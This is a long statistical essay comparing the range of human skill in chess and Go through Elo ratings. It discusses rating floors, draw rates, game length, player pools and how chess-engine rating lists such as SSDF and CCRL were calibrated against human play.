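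The 25-game minimum also affects the comparison. With every player included, the standard deviation is 140.4 for Go and 123.8 for chess, so Go's is only 13% larger, compared with 62% under the 25-game minimum. With a minimum of 100 games, the figures are 296.2 and 188.3, a difference of 57%. Including everyone compresses both distributions because so many ratings remain near the starting value. The comparisons that require a minimum number of games are therefore better evidence, but only 1,023 Go players meet the 100-game minimum.

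Duersch and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the population of players. If every chess player in the data had the same skill, the ratings would bunch around zero and chess would look like a game of chance. The spread would also be too narrow if strong players met only strong opponents and weak players only weak ones, because the best player in each group would get a similar rating.

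The row with random results is their benchmark for the courts. They picked half of the chess games at random and replaced each result with a coin flip, adjusted to keep draws as common as before. They propose counting any game with a narrower spread than this hybrid as predominantly a game of chance. Backgammon and poker both have narrower spreads. Poker has about the same spread as chess with three-quarters of its results replaced.

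In the hybrid, replacing half the results cut the standard deviation from 171.7 to 44.9, a reduction of 74%. The standard deviation is therefore not proportional to the share of skill in a game, so Go's 62% lead doesn't mean that it requires 62% more skill than chess.

Backgammon looks very different in Robertie's list, where its 8 steps at 75% would cover more than 1,500 points. He counted from the best player to a beginner, while Duersch and colleagues cut off the extremes. To compare games fairly, he also wanted each contest to last four to five hours, like a tournament chess game, so his unit for backgammon is a match to 25 points rather than a single game. A player who wins 53.6% of short matches leads by about 25 Elo points. If we count 25 of those matches as one contest, the same player wins 64% of contests and leads by about 100 points.

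### Spans under different beginners

To compare the full range of skill in the two games, we have to choose a beginner level for each. For chess, the table below uses Magnus Carlsen's peak FIDE rating of 2882 as the top and three ratings for a beginner: 100, the lowest in the US Chess system; 800, an assumed level for a casual adult; and 1400, FIDE's present floor. For Go, the top is 2940 GoR, the European value for a 9-dan professional, and the beginner is either 20 kyu, the old European floor, or 30 kyu, the new one.

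The EGF formula from the previous section converts the Go ranks to Elo. A 30 kyu player is rated −900, which is 4,200 points below the formula's ceiling of 3300, and the professional is 360 points below it. The ratio of these two distances is 11.67, and multiplying its base-10 logarithm, 1.067, by 2,800 gives a gap of 2,987 Elo points.

| Game | Beginner | Span in Elo points | Steps at 75% | Steps at 60% |
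|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | 2,782 | 14.6 | 39.5 |
| Chess | 800 | 2,082 | 10.9 | 29.6 |
| Chess | 1400 | 1,482 | 7.8 | 21.0 |
| Go | 20 kyu | 2,657 | 13.9 | 37.7 |
| Go | 30 kyu | 2,987 | 15.7 | 42.4 |

Go has the wider span in five of the six possible pairings of a chess beginner with a Go beginner. Its lead ranges from 205 points, with the lowest floor in each game, to 1,505 points, when a 30-kyu Go player is paired with a chess player rated 1400. In the remaining pairing, a chess player rated 100 and a 20-kyu Go player, chess is wider by 125 points. Depending on which official rating floors are used, one could conclude that Go is twice as deep as chess or slightly shallower.

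The choice of floor matters more in chess, where it changes the span by 1,300 points. Lowering the Go floor by ten ranks adds only 331, because each rank at that level covers few points under the current formula.

FIDE's 2024 correction shows that a rating floor may be a poor measure of skill. It raised a player rated 1000 to 1400, which cut the gap to Carlsen's peak from 1,882 points to 1,482 even though the player had not played a game. The row that starts from 100 has a different weakness, because it subtracts a US Chess floor from a FIDE rating. A span measured entirely on the US scale, where ratings run slightly higher, would be wider and closer to the 30-kyu figure for Go.

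A federation's lowest rating isn't the rating of a typical beginner. US Chess has no single beginner's level because it takes a newcomer's age into account. The software library skillratings starts new Go players at a GoR of 0, about 21 kyu, but only as a default.

The weakest ranks also have the least evidence behind them, because the old European floor hid the differences between them. De Vos tried to recover some true ranks from games in which a supposed 20 kyu received a surprisingly large handicap, but he told Uberdude and Pio2001 that most of the information was still lost. *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe*, the European Go Database's home page, also states that past ranks will stay as they are because correcting them is practically impossible. The 331 points between 20 and 30 kyu therefore come mostly from extending a curve that the federation fitted to stronger players.

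It would be better to define a beginner the same way for both games. We could use adults who have played 50 games since learning the rules, or programs that choose legal moves at random. A random program is easy to reproduce, but it is far weaker than any person who is trying to win. In the forum thread *Strength as error distribution* (2020), with moha, Friday9i and lightvector, de Vos offered a rough conversion that put random play in Go at about 0 Elo and 19 kyu at 800. He added that no one really knew the values for the weakest players.

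Boidhre, a user in *Playing other abstract board games*, had heard a chess rating of 1000 described as that of a bright beginner and thought it might correspond to 17 or 18 kyu in Go. Measured from those levels, the span of human skill is 1,882 points in chess and about 2,560 in Go. Go's span is clearly wider by this measure, but the comparison is based on one player's impression.

In Go, too, the span depends on the rating chosen as the top. The best professionals are stronger than a typical 9 dan, and by de Vos's conversion the world's leading player was at about 3050 GoR. Moving the top from 2940 to 3050 adds 443 Elo points by the EGF formula, more than lowering the floor by ten ranks does. Go would then have the wider span in all six pairings. But 3050 is close to the formula's ceiling, where a small error in GoR becomes a large error in Elo.

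The formula makes a larger difference than any of these choices. Under the curve used before 2021, which the European Go Database's *EGF Official ratings system* still documents, the span from 20 kyu to a 9-dan professional was about 4,200 Elo points, compared with 2,657 now. That curve would make the Go range much wider than the chess range, whichever floor is used. De Vos wrote in *New EGF algorithm implemented* that the earlier curve had been "more like a guess", because few results were available in 1996. The current curve is better because it is based on far more games, but anyone who finds an old estimate of the Go span should check which curve it used.

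A wider span doesn't show that a game takes longer to learn. In *Playing other abstract board games*, the user amnal pointed out that a game could have more levels but let people climb them faster. A span also counts every 1,000 points equally. Another user, jts, thought the first 1,000 points in either game might take a week or two, whereas the last 1,000 take years that most players never put in.

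### Why small gaps may not add up

No tournament pairs a 30 kyu with a 9-dan professional, so every figure in the table comes from adding up smaller gaps. In the data of Duersch and colleagues, chess opponents were 113 points apart on average, and Go opponents 220. European Go tournaments also pair players of similar strength. Estimates of larger gaps rely on the rating formula.

If Elo's model held exactly, we could safely add the rating gaps between players. Suppose A has odds of 3 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 3 to 1 against C. Under the model these odds multiply, so A has odds of 9 to 1 against C. On the Elo scale, odds of 3 to 1 are a gap of 191 points and odds of 9 to 1 are a gap of 382. Adding the two small gaps therefore gives the same result as calculating the gap from games between A and C alone.

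Cauwet and colleagues compared the two calculations for sets of game-playing programs that differed mainly in how many trial games they simulated before each move. They found that the summed gaps disagreed with the direct result of the strongest program against the weakest, and concluded that the Elo model describes large differences in strength poorly. They noted that an earlier review of chess ratings had found the same. They prefer the summed version because it is closer to their measure of depth. But depth is itself a chain of small gaps, so the agreement doesn't show that the sum predicts the direct result better.

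The chess hybrid with random results shows how such a disagreement can arise. Half of its games are coin flips, so even a perfect player can't score more than 75% on average. Yet the rating gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles implies an expected score of 79.4%, which is impossible. When Duersch and colleagues recalculate with a formula that includes the ceiling, the expected score falls to 72.4%.

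In this hybrid, a player who scores 60% overall must score 70% in the games that aren't coin flips, because the average of 70% and 50% is 60%. If two players are ten such steps apart, the stronger one wins practically all of those games and half of the coin flips, for 75% overall. Their head-to-head score implies a gap of 191 Elo points, but the ten steps add up to 704.

Ordinary chess and Go have no random element, but strong players sometimes lose through illness, a misread clock or one terrible move. If such accidents decide even a small share of games regardless of strength, they limit the favourite's expected score. Cauwet and colleagues suggest borrowing from exam statistics, where some models set a minimum and a maximum chance of success for everyone.

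A ceiling makes the sum of small rating gaps too large, but the sum can also be too small. In Berg's chess data, favourites scored less than the formula predicted in games between humans and more than it predicted in games between engines. Adding up small gaps would therefore tend to overstate a span between humans and understate one between engines.

One odd pairing can also distort a whole chain. In another experiment, Cauwet and colleagues tested versions of the program GnuGo at a variant called Killall-Go, in which White wins by keeping a single stone alive. Each version ran 50 more simulations per move than the one before. With Black receiving four handicap stones on a 9×9 board, the first ten versions spanned 774 points. Adding the eleventh, which ran only 10% more simulations than the tenth but beat it very easily, raised the span to 1,191. In ordinary Go, adding the same version raised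 the span only from 328 to 329.

Human rating pools are less easily distorted by a single unusual matchup because thousands of players connect each level to the next. A ceiling on the favourite's score would still affect them, though. The 2,987-point span in Go implies that a 30 kyu should beat a 9-dan professional about once in 29 million games. Professionals probably lose because of illness or running out of time far more often than that, so a direct match between the two would give a smaller rating gap than the one in the table.

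## Why the spans differ

Draws are the best-documented reason why chess ratings lie closer together than Go ratings. Go games are also longer, which may widen the span, but the only evidence for this comes from a model. The measured spread also depends on who is in the rating pool and how long they have to think. The choice of pool can change the spread by as much as the difference between chess and Go.

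### How draws compress a lead

A draw gives each player half a point, which pulls the stronger player's average score towards 0.5. Suppose the stronger player wins 20% of games, loses 5% and draws 75%. The expected score is 0.20 + 0.375 = 0.575, which corresponds to a lead of about 53 Elo points. If only the games with a winner counted, the same player would score 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of about 241 points.

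For small leads, a simple rule connects the two figures:

Elo lead ≈ (1 − d) × decisive lead

If 30% of games end in draws, the stronger player's Elo lead is about 30% smaller than it would be if calculated from wins and losses only. Almost every Go game has a winner, so the two leads are practically the same in Go.

A high draw rate also limits how large a rating lead can be. A player who draws 75% of games against an opponent and wins the rest scores 0.625 per game, which is a lead of 89 Elo points. If 98% of games are draws, the largest possible lead is 7 points.

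Draws become more common as players get stronger. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) estimates draw rates from 3.9 million classical tournament games. The table shows the estimates for two players with the same rating.

| Rating of both players | Draws, March 2015 to February 2020 | Draws, September 2021 to November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
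| 1700 | 27% | 29% |
| 2000 | 30% | 35% |
| 2300 | 40% | 45% |

If players replayed every draw until someone won, and the odds of winning rather than losing stayed the same, the 600 Elo points from 1700 to 2300 would stretch to about 870 points of decisive lead. This estimate comes from applying the rule at each level in that range, with the earlier draw rates. The bottom of the scale would stretch less because draws are rarer there. In 4.78 million games that Acher and Esnault (2016) collected from online databases for *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, players with low ratings rarely drew, while stronger players drew about half the time.

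Qi (2026), in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, puts the draw rate as high as 65–75% for elite humans and 95% for the best engines. All 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match were drawn. The draw rate depends on incentives as well as strength. Qi found noticeably fewer draws than usual among players rated 2700 or more in March 2026, and attributes this partly to the Candidates Tournament, where a win is worth much more than a draw.

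A rating alone doesn't determine the draw rate either. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), Stockfish played itself at reduced strength and drew 1.1% of games at a nominal rating of 1320, 12.8% at 2000 and 16.2% at 2500. Humans rated 2000 draw more than twice as often as the engine did at that setting. The engine's nominal ratings may not match FIDE's, and humans can agree to a draw in a position that a weakened engine would win or lose.

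Ben-Moshe and Genesove also found that the meaning of a rating gap had changed. After the pandemic, players with a given rating drew as often as higher-rated players had before it, and a 100-point lead corresponded to about 79 points on the earlier scale. The median rating hardly changed, moving from 1951 to 1928. They suspect that players improved by studying with Stockfish 12, a much stronger free engine released in September 2020, but their data don't include moves or engine use. Rating deflation could produce a similar pattern. FIDE's 2024 correction added 120 points at 1700, where Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimate a shift of 206.

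In Go, an improvement shared by all players need not leave any trace in the results, because there is no draw rate to rise.

### Models that treat draws separately

Statisticians have developed alternatives to Elo's formula that predict wins, losses and draws separately. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, proposed one in which stronger players draw more often. Leaving aside the advantage of playing White, the chances that A wins, B wins or they draw are in the proportions

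e^a : e^b : e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)(a + b)/2)

where a and b are the players' strengths. One unit of strength equals about 174 Elo points, and zero corresponds to a rating of 1500. The parameter β₀ sets how common draws are at that level. If β₁ is positive, draws become more common as both players get stronger.

Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019 and got β₀ = −0.471 and β₁ = 0.120. For two players rated 1500, wins, losses and draws are in the proportions 1 : 1 : 0.624, so they draw 0.624 / 2.624, or 23.8%, of their games. The same calculation gives 26% at 1700, 31% at 2000 and 35% at 2300. The figures for 1700 and 2000 are within a percentage point of Ben-Moshe and Genesove's rates before the pandemic, while the figure for 2300 is 5 points lower than theirs. The model also fitted the US Open games much better than an older model with a constant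 draw rate and a constant advantage for White.

Glickman also allowed White's advantage to grow with the players' strength, though he describes the initial evidence for this as less conclusive. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) finds that evidence unconvincing and leaves the effect out, since tournaments usually try to give players White and Black equally often. That balance should also keep the effect from changing the span much.

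In Glickman's model, the odds of a win against a loss are e^(a − b), where a and b are the two players' strengths, whatever the draw rate. The gap in strength therefore depends only on the ratio of wins to losses. A player who wins 20% of games, loses 5% and draws the rest leads by 241 points under this model, instead of 53 under standard Elo, which counts a draw as half a win. Using the model for official ratings would stretch the scale most where draws are most common.

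Correspondence chess is an extreme case because players are allowed to use engines. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports that about 98% of games in many tournaments now end in draws. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) studies ratings in games where the chance of a draw depends on the players' strength, using data and funding from the International Correspondence Chess Federation. Suppose a correspondence player wins 1.5% of games, loses 0.5% and draws the rest. Elo's formula gives this player a lead of 3 to 4 points, while Glickman's model gives a lead of 191. When nearly every game is a draw, the results provide little information about how far apart the best players are, so the spread of ratings at the top depends heavily on the model.

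Changing the scoring would also change the span. In November 2025, correspondence chess players began testing Venceslav Rutar's scoring system as a tiebreaker. It scores a win 5–0, an equal draw 2–2, and a draw in which one side has more material 3–1. If a rating system counted 3–1 as a score of 0.75, some drawn games would add to the stronger player's rating lead instead of reducing it.

### Unbalanced openings

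Engine testers also avoid draws by starting games from positions in which White already has a clear advantage. The engines play each position twice, swapping colours. A slightly stronger engine can then win as White and hold a draw as Black.

Pohl, in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, tested this by having the engines Stockfish 16 and Torch 1 play 1,000 games from each set of openings, at three minutes per game plus one second per move.

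| Openings | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Elo lead | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 64, 916, 20 | 15 | 202 |
| Unbalanced | 375, 470, 155 | 78 | 153 |
| More unbalanced | 430, 329, 241 | 67 | 101 |

The engines are the same in every row, but Stockfish's Elo lead is five times as large in the second row as in the first. The decisive lead also changes, because many of the extra wins and losses come from the opening advantage. Leaving out draws therefore doesn't give a fixed measure of skill. The decisive lead in the first row is also uncertain, since only 84 games had a winner.

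Pohl warns that the Elo lead shrinks again if the openings are too unbalanced, because White wins both games of a pair, which then ends 1–1. But in his longer tests of 3,000 games, the lead fell only from 80 points with the mildest openings to 75 with the most unbalanced, a difference within sampling error.

A test in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* supports the warning more clearly. One copy of Stockfish searched twice as many positions as another but still lost 122 of 1,000 games. The games came in 500 pairs, so about a quarter of the openings were too lopsided for the stronger copy to win the pair.

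Stockfish's developers adopted one of Pohl's sets of unbalanced openings for their own tests in August 2021. Pohl expected it to reduce the draw rate from about 90% to about 50% (*New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, 2021). Fewer draws make small improvements easier to detect, but they also change what a rating point means.

Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo Dragon, pointed out in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that if some testers use unbalanced openings and others don't, an engine's rating depends on how many of its games come from each group. In *Testing depend largely on good Openings* (2022), he noted that the top five engines on a CCRL list with fairly balanced openings were within four Elo points. A list quoted in *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025) put Stockfish 17.1 14 points ahead of Torch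 2, with draw rates of 74% and 76%. Small gaps at the top of such a list don't show that the engines play equally well.

Go doesn't need this remedy, since komi already prevents almost all draws.

### Length and chance

A rating gap also depends on how much play goes into one result. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a post on an online forum, illustrates this with two invented games. In deca-chess, two people play ten games of chess, and whoever wins more of them wins. In coin-chess, they flip a three-sided coin. Each player wins on one side, and on the third they play a game of chess to decide.

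A player who is 100 points ahead at ordinary chess wins 64% of games if there are no draws. In deca-chess, this player has a 73% chance of winning at least six games and a 16% chance of a 5–5 tie, so the expected score is 0.81 if a tie counts as half a win. In coin-chess, the expected score is one third from lucky flips plus a third of 0.64, or 0.55.

| Contest | Stronger player's score | Rating gap | Steps at 60% if chess has a span of 2,800 points |
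|---|---|---|---|
| One game of chess | 0.64 | 100 | 40 |
| Deca-chess | 0.81 | about 250 | 98 |
| Coin-chess | 0.55 | 33 | 12 |

To score 60% at coin-chess, a player has to win 80% of the chess games, which takes a lead of 241 chess points. To score 60% at deca-chess, a player has to win only 54% of the chess games, which takes a lead of 29 points. By this count, deca-chess is eight times as deep as coin-chess, although the players know the same things about chess in all three contests.

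One commenter on the post objected that deca-chess also tests stamina and pacing, because the ten games are played in a row. That doesn't affect the arithmetic, which is based on the same 64% chance in every game.

A game of Go takes about three times as many moves as a game of chess, so it may resemble a longer match. In *Playing other abstract board games*, one user argued, without giving data, that a longer game gives players more chances to make mistakes, so the gap between the best and worst play must be greater.

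In a simple model, each move adds a small error to a player's total, and the player with the lower total wins. Tripling the length of the game triples the stronger player's average advantage, but luck grows only by a factor of √3 because random errors partly cancel out. The advantage relative to luck therefore grows by a factor of 3/√3, or about 1.73, and a 100-point lead becomes about 173 points. Playing to two wins, as in the earlier example, raised the lead only to 151 points, because each game in a match counts equally however clearly someone won it.

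If length had this effect, and chess and Go were otherwise alike, the Go span would be 73% wider than the chess span. Draws in chess would increase the difference, perhaps to double. The measured differences are smaller. Go's span is 7% wider when measured from the lowest rating floor in each game, and the spread of its ratings is 62% wider in Duersch and colleagues' data. Either length has less effect than in the model, or something else widens the chess span.

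The spans may differ because mistakes add up differently in the two games. A single blunder can decide a game of chess, however many good moves come before it. In Go, many mistakes lose a few points each, and these losses add up in the final score. The number of moves may therefore be a poor guide to how many separate chances the stronger player gets.

Comparing short and long chess games wouldn't show whether longer games widen the rating span, because the rating gap itself affects game length. Acher and Esnault found that games shortened from about 80 moves, counting both players, to about 60 when one player was much stronger. A better test would have the same people play many games of Go on a small board and on a full one, then compare the rating gaps. For now, only the model supports the claim that Go's greater length explains its wider span.

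### Who is in the pool

The spread of chess ratings depends on who collected them and how. Duersch and colleagues calculated their own ratings and found a standard deviation of 172 points for chess and 279 for Go. Ben-Moshe and Genesove used official FIDE ratings, counting a player's rating once for every game played. For chess before the pandemic, they found a standard deviation of 266 points, almost as large as the Go figure, even though they left out anyone rated below 1500.

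New players are often much weaker than a pool's regular players. In the US Open data, Glickman estimated that the 70 entrants without a rating had an average strength of about 910 on the US Chess scale. A database that omits such players misses much of the lower end of the span.

A larger pool of players tends to have a higher top rating. If skill follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points, the best of 1,000 players should be about 650 points above average, and the best of 100,000 about 880. The larger pool's span therefore extends about 230 points higher, even if the game and the average player are the same. Standard deviations and percentiles depend much less on the number of players.

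Training and starting age should matter too, but the game records that Ben-Moshe and Genesove used include ratings and results but not hours of practice. The user palapiku suggested a rough model in *Playing other abstract board games*. In it, each player has a strength, which might represent hours of study, and the odds of winning depend on the ratio between two players' strengths. Doubling the hours would then add 120 Elo points, and multiplying them by ten would add 400.

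Someone who starts at six and practises two hours a day has about 10,000 hours of practice by twenty. An adult who plays an hour a week has about 520 hours after ten years. Under the model, the first player is rated roughly 500 points higher. If one game attracts more children who train seriously and another attracts more adults who play casually, their spans will differ for reasons that have little to do with the rules.

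Palapiku called the model oversimplified, and it can't explain the full span. Under the model, a gap of 2,987 points would require one player to have studied 29 million times as long as the other, but an 80-year life contains only about 700,000 hours. Over at least part of the range, strength must grow faster than hours of study, or players must differ in how much they gain from each hour.

The span also depends on how consistently people play. Suppose each player's level varies from game to game along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, and one player's average level is 200 points higher than the other's. The stronger player then scores an average of 0.76 points per game. If both standard deviations double while the average levels stay the same, that score falls to 0.64, and the rating gap shrinks from 200 points to about 100.

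This helps explain why a Go rank is worth so few Elo points among beginners. In the same thread, Boidhre doubted that ranks below 20 kyu meant much, and asked whether anyone would bet on a 22 kyu against a 25 kyu who took two handicap stones. Hyperpape said he would risk $20 on it, but thought the same bet on a 5 dan against a 2 dan had better odds. They disagreed about whether the weakest ranks were useful, but agreed that stronger players were more consistent.

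### Time controls

In Go, more thinking time should usually widen the gap between players if both make fewer careless mistakes and the stronger player benefits at least as much. In chess, more time can also lead to more draws, which narrows the gap. Suppose a favourite wins 55% of fast games, draws 20% and loses 25%. With more time, the same player wins 40%, draws 50% and loses 10%. The ratio of wins to losses rises from 2.2 to 4, but the expected score is 0.65 in both cases, so the Elo lead stays at 108 points.

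Those percentages are invented, but draw rates do vary with the type of game. For this reason, Ben-Moshe and Genesove kept only classical games, which give each player at least 90 minutes for the first 40 moves. Qi mentions proposals to replace classical chess at the top level with faster formats so that more games have a winner.

The effect is strongest among engines. A user in *The trouble with UHO* noted that with long time controls and powerful computers, top engines playing from normal openings draw nearly every game, so the measured difference between them is roughly zero Elo. Measurements of the human spans in chess and Go should therefore use similar time controls, although even then extra time might widen one span and leave the other unchanged.

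### Does a wider span mean a deeper game?

Some players take a wide span as evidence that a game is deep, meaning that it has many levels of understanding to discover. Others argue that winning percentages can't show this. *Playing other abstract board games* contains a long debate on the point, with chess and Go as the main examples.

Herman Hiddema, a Dutch 4 dan, invented 3-go, in which the first player to win two games of Go wins the match. It has a wider Elo range than Go but is no harder to learn. Palapiku proposed a variant with the opposite effect, Go 2.0, in which a coin flip decides half of the results. Go 2.0 has far fewer skill levels than Go, even though winning the Go game takes the same skill.

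Palapiku also described a game with no skill. Everyone receives a random number, and when two people meet, a computer picks the winner with odds that depend on the ratio of their numbers. If the numbers vary enough, the game has a huge number of levels. Hyperpape, who generally defended the measure, raised the similar problem that a contest in multiplying large numbers in one's head might have a wider Elo range than chess or Go, even though the skill would be rather mechanical.

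Another of palapiku's arguments depended on the old European formula. He said that the ranks from 30 to 20 kyu covered as much Elo as those from 1 kyu to 9 dan, although players pass through the first range quickly and most never complete the second. Under the current formula, the first range covers 331 points and the second, measured up to a 9-dan professional, covers about 1,560. This removes much of the mismatch between points and effort.

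The user jts replied that effort and depth are separate. He compared depth to the height of a mountain, which we measure in metres and not by how tired the climbers get. He argued that in a shallow game, a move that looks sensible to someone who has just learned the rules is sensible, while in a deeper game, better players keep finding reasons to reject what the level below them would play. He couldn't see how such knowledge could exist without helping people win.

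That is a good reason to expect depth to widen a span, at least in a game people have studied for a long time. But a span can also widen for other reasons, as it does in 3-go and the random-number game. Jts accepted that adding luck could narrow a game's Elo range. His measure therefore works best for comparing games with similar amounts of luck and similar lengths, and chess and Go differ in length.

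Palapiku's last objection was that the best humans are still far from perfect play in both games. If so, the span reflects only how much people can learn. Another user compared this to measuring a mountain by how high hikers get before they give up. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know how deep a game is, but it matters less for comparing programs with people, because human ability is the intended standard there.

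*Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* proposes measuring skill in units based on a player's own effort. In a hypothetical tournament, each match has enough rounds to rule out luck, and some players try their hardest in certain matches and play half-heartedly in others. The results show how much a person's level changes between half-hearted play and full effort. That difference is the unit, and the depth of the game is the number of these units between the worst player and the best.

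If the span in chess is 2,800 points and the typical difference between slack and full effort is 280, the game is ten units deep. In deca-chess, small rating gaps grow about two and a half times, but the effort interval grows with them, so the depth is still about ten. Coin-chess should also give ten, because the coin flips average out over the long matches and the method uses only which player wins more often than not.

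Someone in the replies suggested dividing the Elo range by playing time instead. The author thought this would correct for deca-chess but not for coin-chess, where a lucky coin flip can end the game immediately. Correcting for game length could reverse the order of chess and Go. Dividing by the √3 from the model above would reduce Go's range from 2,987 points to about 1,720, compared with 2,782 for chess.

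Measuring depth in units of effort also has a flaw. In a contest over who is taller, effort makes almost no difference, so dividing by that difference gives an enormous depth. The same happens in a contest over who has spent the most on trading cards. The author agreed that the proposal didn't solve this and suggested also considering how much people improve over time when they try. That might exclude height, but the post doesn't work out how to combine the two measures or give effort intervals for chess or Go.

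## Rating programs that have left the human pool

The best chess and Go programs rarely play serious games against people any more, so their ratings come from games against other programs. Those games measure the gaps between programs. Measuring how far a program is above human players requires games against people, and for the strongest programs these are few and often decades old.

### The Swedish list and its human games

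The SSDF, the Swedish association that has rated chess computers since 1984, originally tied its ratings closely to those of human players. In a Q&A from about 1995, it explained that it had set the level of the whole list using the results of several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments. The level followed the Swedish national ratings, which ran about 150 points below the American ones.

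The other games took place in members' homes, at 40 moves in two hours. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games, usually in matches of 20. The testers considered matches between opponents more than 400 points apart meaningless, so the list linked its strongest and weakest programs mainly through chains of matches between more closely rated opponents.

The testers also noticed that the gap between the top and bottom of the list shrank as they played more games, and they suspected a flaw in Elo's system. Chance is a simpler explanation, because ratings based on a few games are more spread out than true strengths, and further games move the extreme ratings closer to the middle. The computer Mephisto Polgar, for example, had a rating of 2057 after 94 games and 1973 after 1,693 games.

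As programs improved, the association found it harder to arrange meaningful games against people. It repeatedly had to correct the level of its ratings, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists the changes.

| Year | Change to the whole list |
|---|---|
| 1985 | −49, then −23 |
| 1986 | −17 to −22 |
| 1987 | −3 |
| 1988 | −18 |
| 1989 | −70 |
| 2000 | −100 |

All seven corrections lowered the ratings, by about 280 points in total. If games between computers had kept the ratings on the human scale without bias, some corrections should have raised them.

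The 2000 correction subtracted 100 points from every rating. A few months earlier, Tomic (2000) had argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that this would not solve the problem, because the top programs' ratings were too high for play against people while the ratings at the bottom were too low. If he was right, the subtraction made the ratings at the bottom even less accurate, and the list needed smaller gaps between programs as well as a lower overall level.

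### From the Swedish list to CCRL

CCRL, the volunteer group behind the best-known engine lists today, based the level of its ratings on the list of the Swedish association SSDF. Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, explained in a forum thread that the group picked 14 engines from the SSDF list of 24 November 2006 and matched its own ratings to theirs. According to Neuhäusler in *Question to the members of the ranking lists*, the SSDF's level dated from 2000 and was based on 115 selected games between people and machines. The association had not answered him, so he assumed that this level still applied.

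Other groups chose different anchors. Two lists, IPON and SWCR, gave the engine Shredder 12 a rating of 2800 on the advice of two German grandmasters. A third, CEGT, gave the older Shredder 9.1 a rating of 2750, and nobody in the thread could remember why. Neuhäusler compared the lists by looking up the same engine version, Rybka 3, on each.

| List | Anchor | Rating of Rybka 3 | Expected score against a human rated 2800 |
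|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL | 14 engines from the SSDF list | 3098 | 0.85 |
| CEGT | Shredder 9.1 at 2750 | 3048 | 0.81 |
| SWCR | Shredder 12 at 2800 | 2851 | 0.57 |
| IPON | Shredder 12 at 2800 | 2848 | 0.57 |

The last column applies Elo's formula as if each list used the human scale. Two of the lists imply that a world-class player would have had a fair chance against Rybka, while the other two imply a heavy loss. The lists' different time controls explain little of the 250-point difference in level. Larry Kaufman, the Komodo developer, thought the 2800 anchor was too low and the CCRL and CEGT levels were too high.

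One tester whose list used the 2800 anchor had written on his website that its ratings did not correlate with human ratings, but readers kept comparing the two. He joked that he should set his weakest engine's rating to zero so that none of the ratings would look like human ones.

Ratings also depend on the software that calculates them from game results. A user in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* found that CCRL rated engines of strong amateur level perhaps 200 to 250 points higher than CEGT did. He attributed the gap to the programs BayesElo and Ordo, which fit ratings to results differently. He suspected that accurate ratings on the human scale would fall between the two lists, but he had very little data from human games.

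The SSDF also continued testing. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games by 435 computers. If the list still uses the level set in 2000, it has more than 1,400 games for each human game used to set that level.

### What the current top ratings mean

Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, led the 16 May blitz list, one of several that CCRL publishes, with a rating of 3792 (CCRL, 2026). The list draws on about 1.96 million games among 2,782 programs. The time control is equivalent to two minutes per game plus one second per move on an Intel i7-4770K, a processor from 2013. Testers adjust the time to their own hardware so that programs get a similar amount of computing.

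Which engine ranks first depends on the rating list. In the update that Banks posted on 5 September 2026, the highest rating is 4101, for Reckless 0.9.0, on the list for shuffled starting positions at 40 moves in two minutes. Stockfish 18 has 4093 on that list. On the other list for shuffled starting positions, Stockfish leads Reckless by seven points.

CCRL gives error margins of about 10 points for the blitz leader and 8 for Reckless. These margins cover luck in the games between engines, but not the choice of 14 engines in 2006 or the 115 games that the Swedish level is based on, either of which could shift every rating together. The update doesn't include a conversion to FIDE ratings, and it advises readers to consult other lists for a better picture of how engines compare.

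Engines may also rank differently in fast games than in slow ones, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* page notes. Draws narrow the rating gaps at the top of these lists, for the reasons given in the previous section. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports that 73% of 3,000 games between Stockfish 18 and the engine Leela were draws, and that Stockfish scored 50.7%.

### How play among relatives stretches a scale

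Suppose a developer copies an engine and makes the copy search one move further ahead. The two engines are otherwise identical, so the extra move decides many of the games between them that have a winner. It changes fewer results against people, who already miss much of what the original finds. The same improvement therefore gains more rating points against the original than it would against people.

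Tomic gave this explanation for the Swedish list, whose programs shared the same main strengths, such as short-range tactics and carefully tuned opening books. Kaufman gave a similar explanation in Neuhäusler's thread and, based on the SSDF's experience, proposed multiplying engine ratings by about 0.75 and then adding a constant. If ten new versions each score 64% against the one before, they add 1,000 points on the engine list but, with Kaufman's factor, only about 750 on the human scale.

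Berg found that favourites score less than Elo predicts among people but more than it predicts among engines, which suggests the same conclusion. In his model, an engine rated 3400 that plays White against one rated 3200 performs as if it were rated 119 points higher. White's usual advantage accounts for about 39 of those points. The remaining 80 make a listed gap of 200 points between engines equivalent to one of 280, whereas the same listed gap between people is equivalent to slightly less than 200.

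The Computer Chess Index (2026) tested the conversion more directly by letting engines with ratings from controlled matches play on the website Lichess. Its data of May 2026 give the approximate rule

Lichess rating ≈ engine rating / 1.8225 + 987

A 100-point gap between engines thus shrinks to about 55 points on Lichess. The table applies the rule to six of the index's 13 accounts.

| Program | Engine rating, blitz | Lichess rating, blitz | Lichess rating by the rule |
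|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 0 | 446 | 987 |
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 1366 | 1614 | 1737 |
| Zeppelin 1.4.0 | 2217 | 1961 | 2203 |
| Anodos 1.3.0 | 2547 | 2311 | 2385 |
| Stockfish 18 | 3083 | 2628 | 2679 |
| Stockfish 18 | 3582 | 2981 | 2952 |

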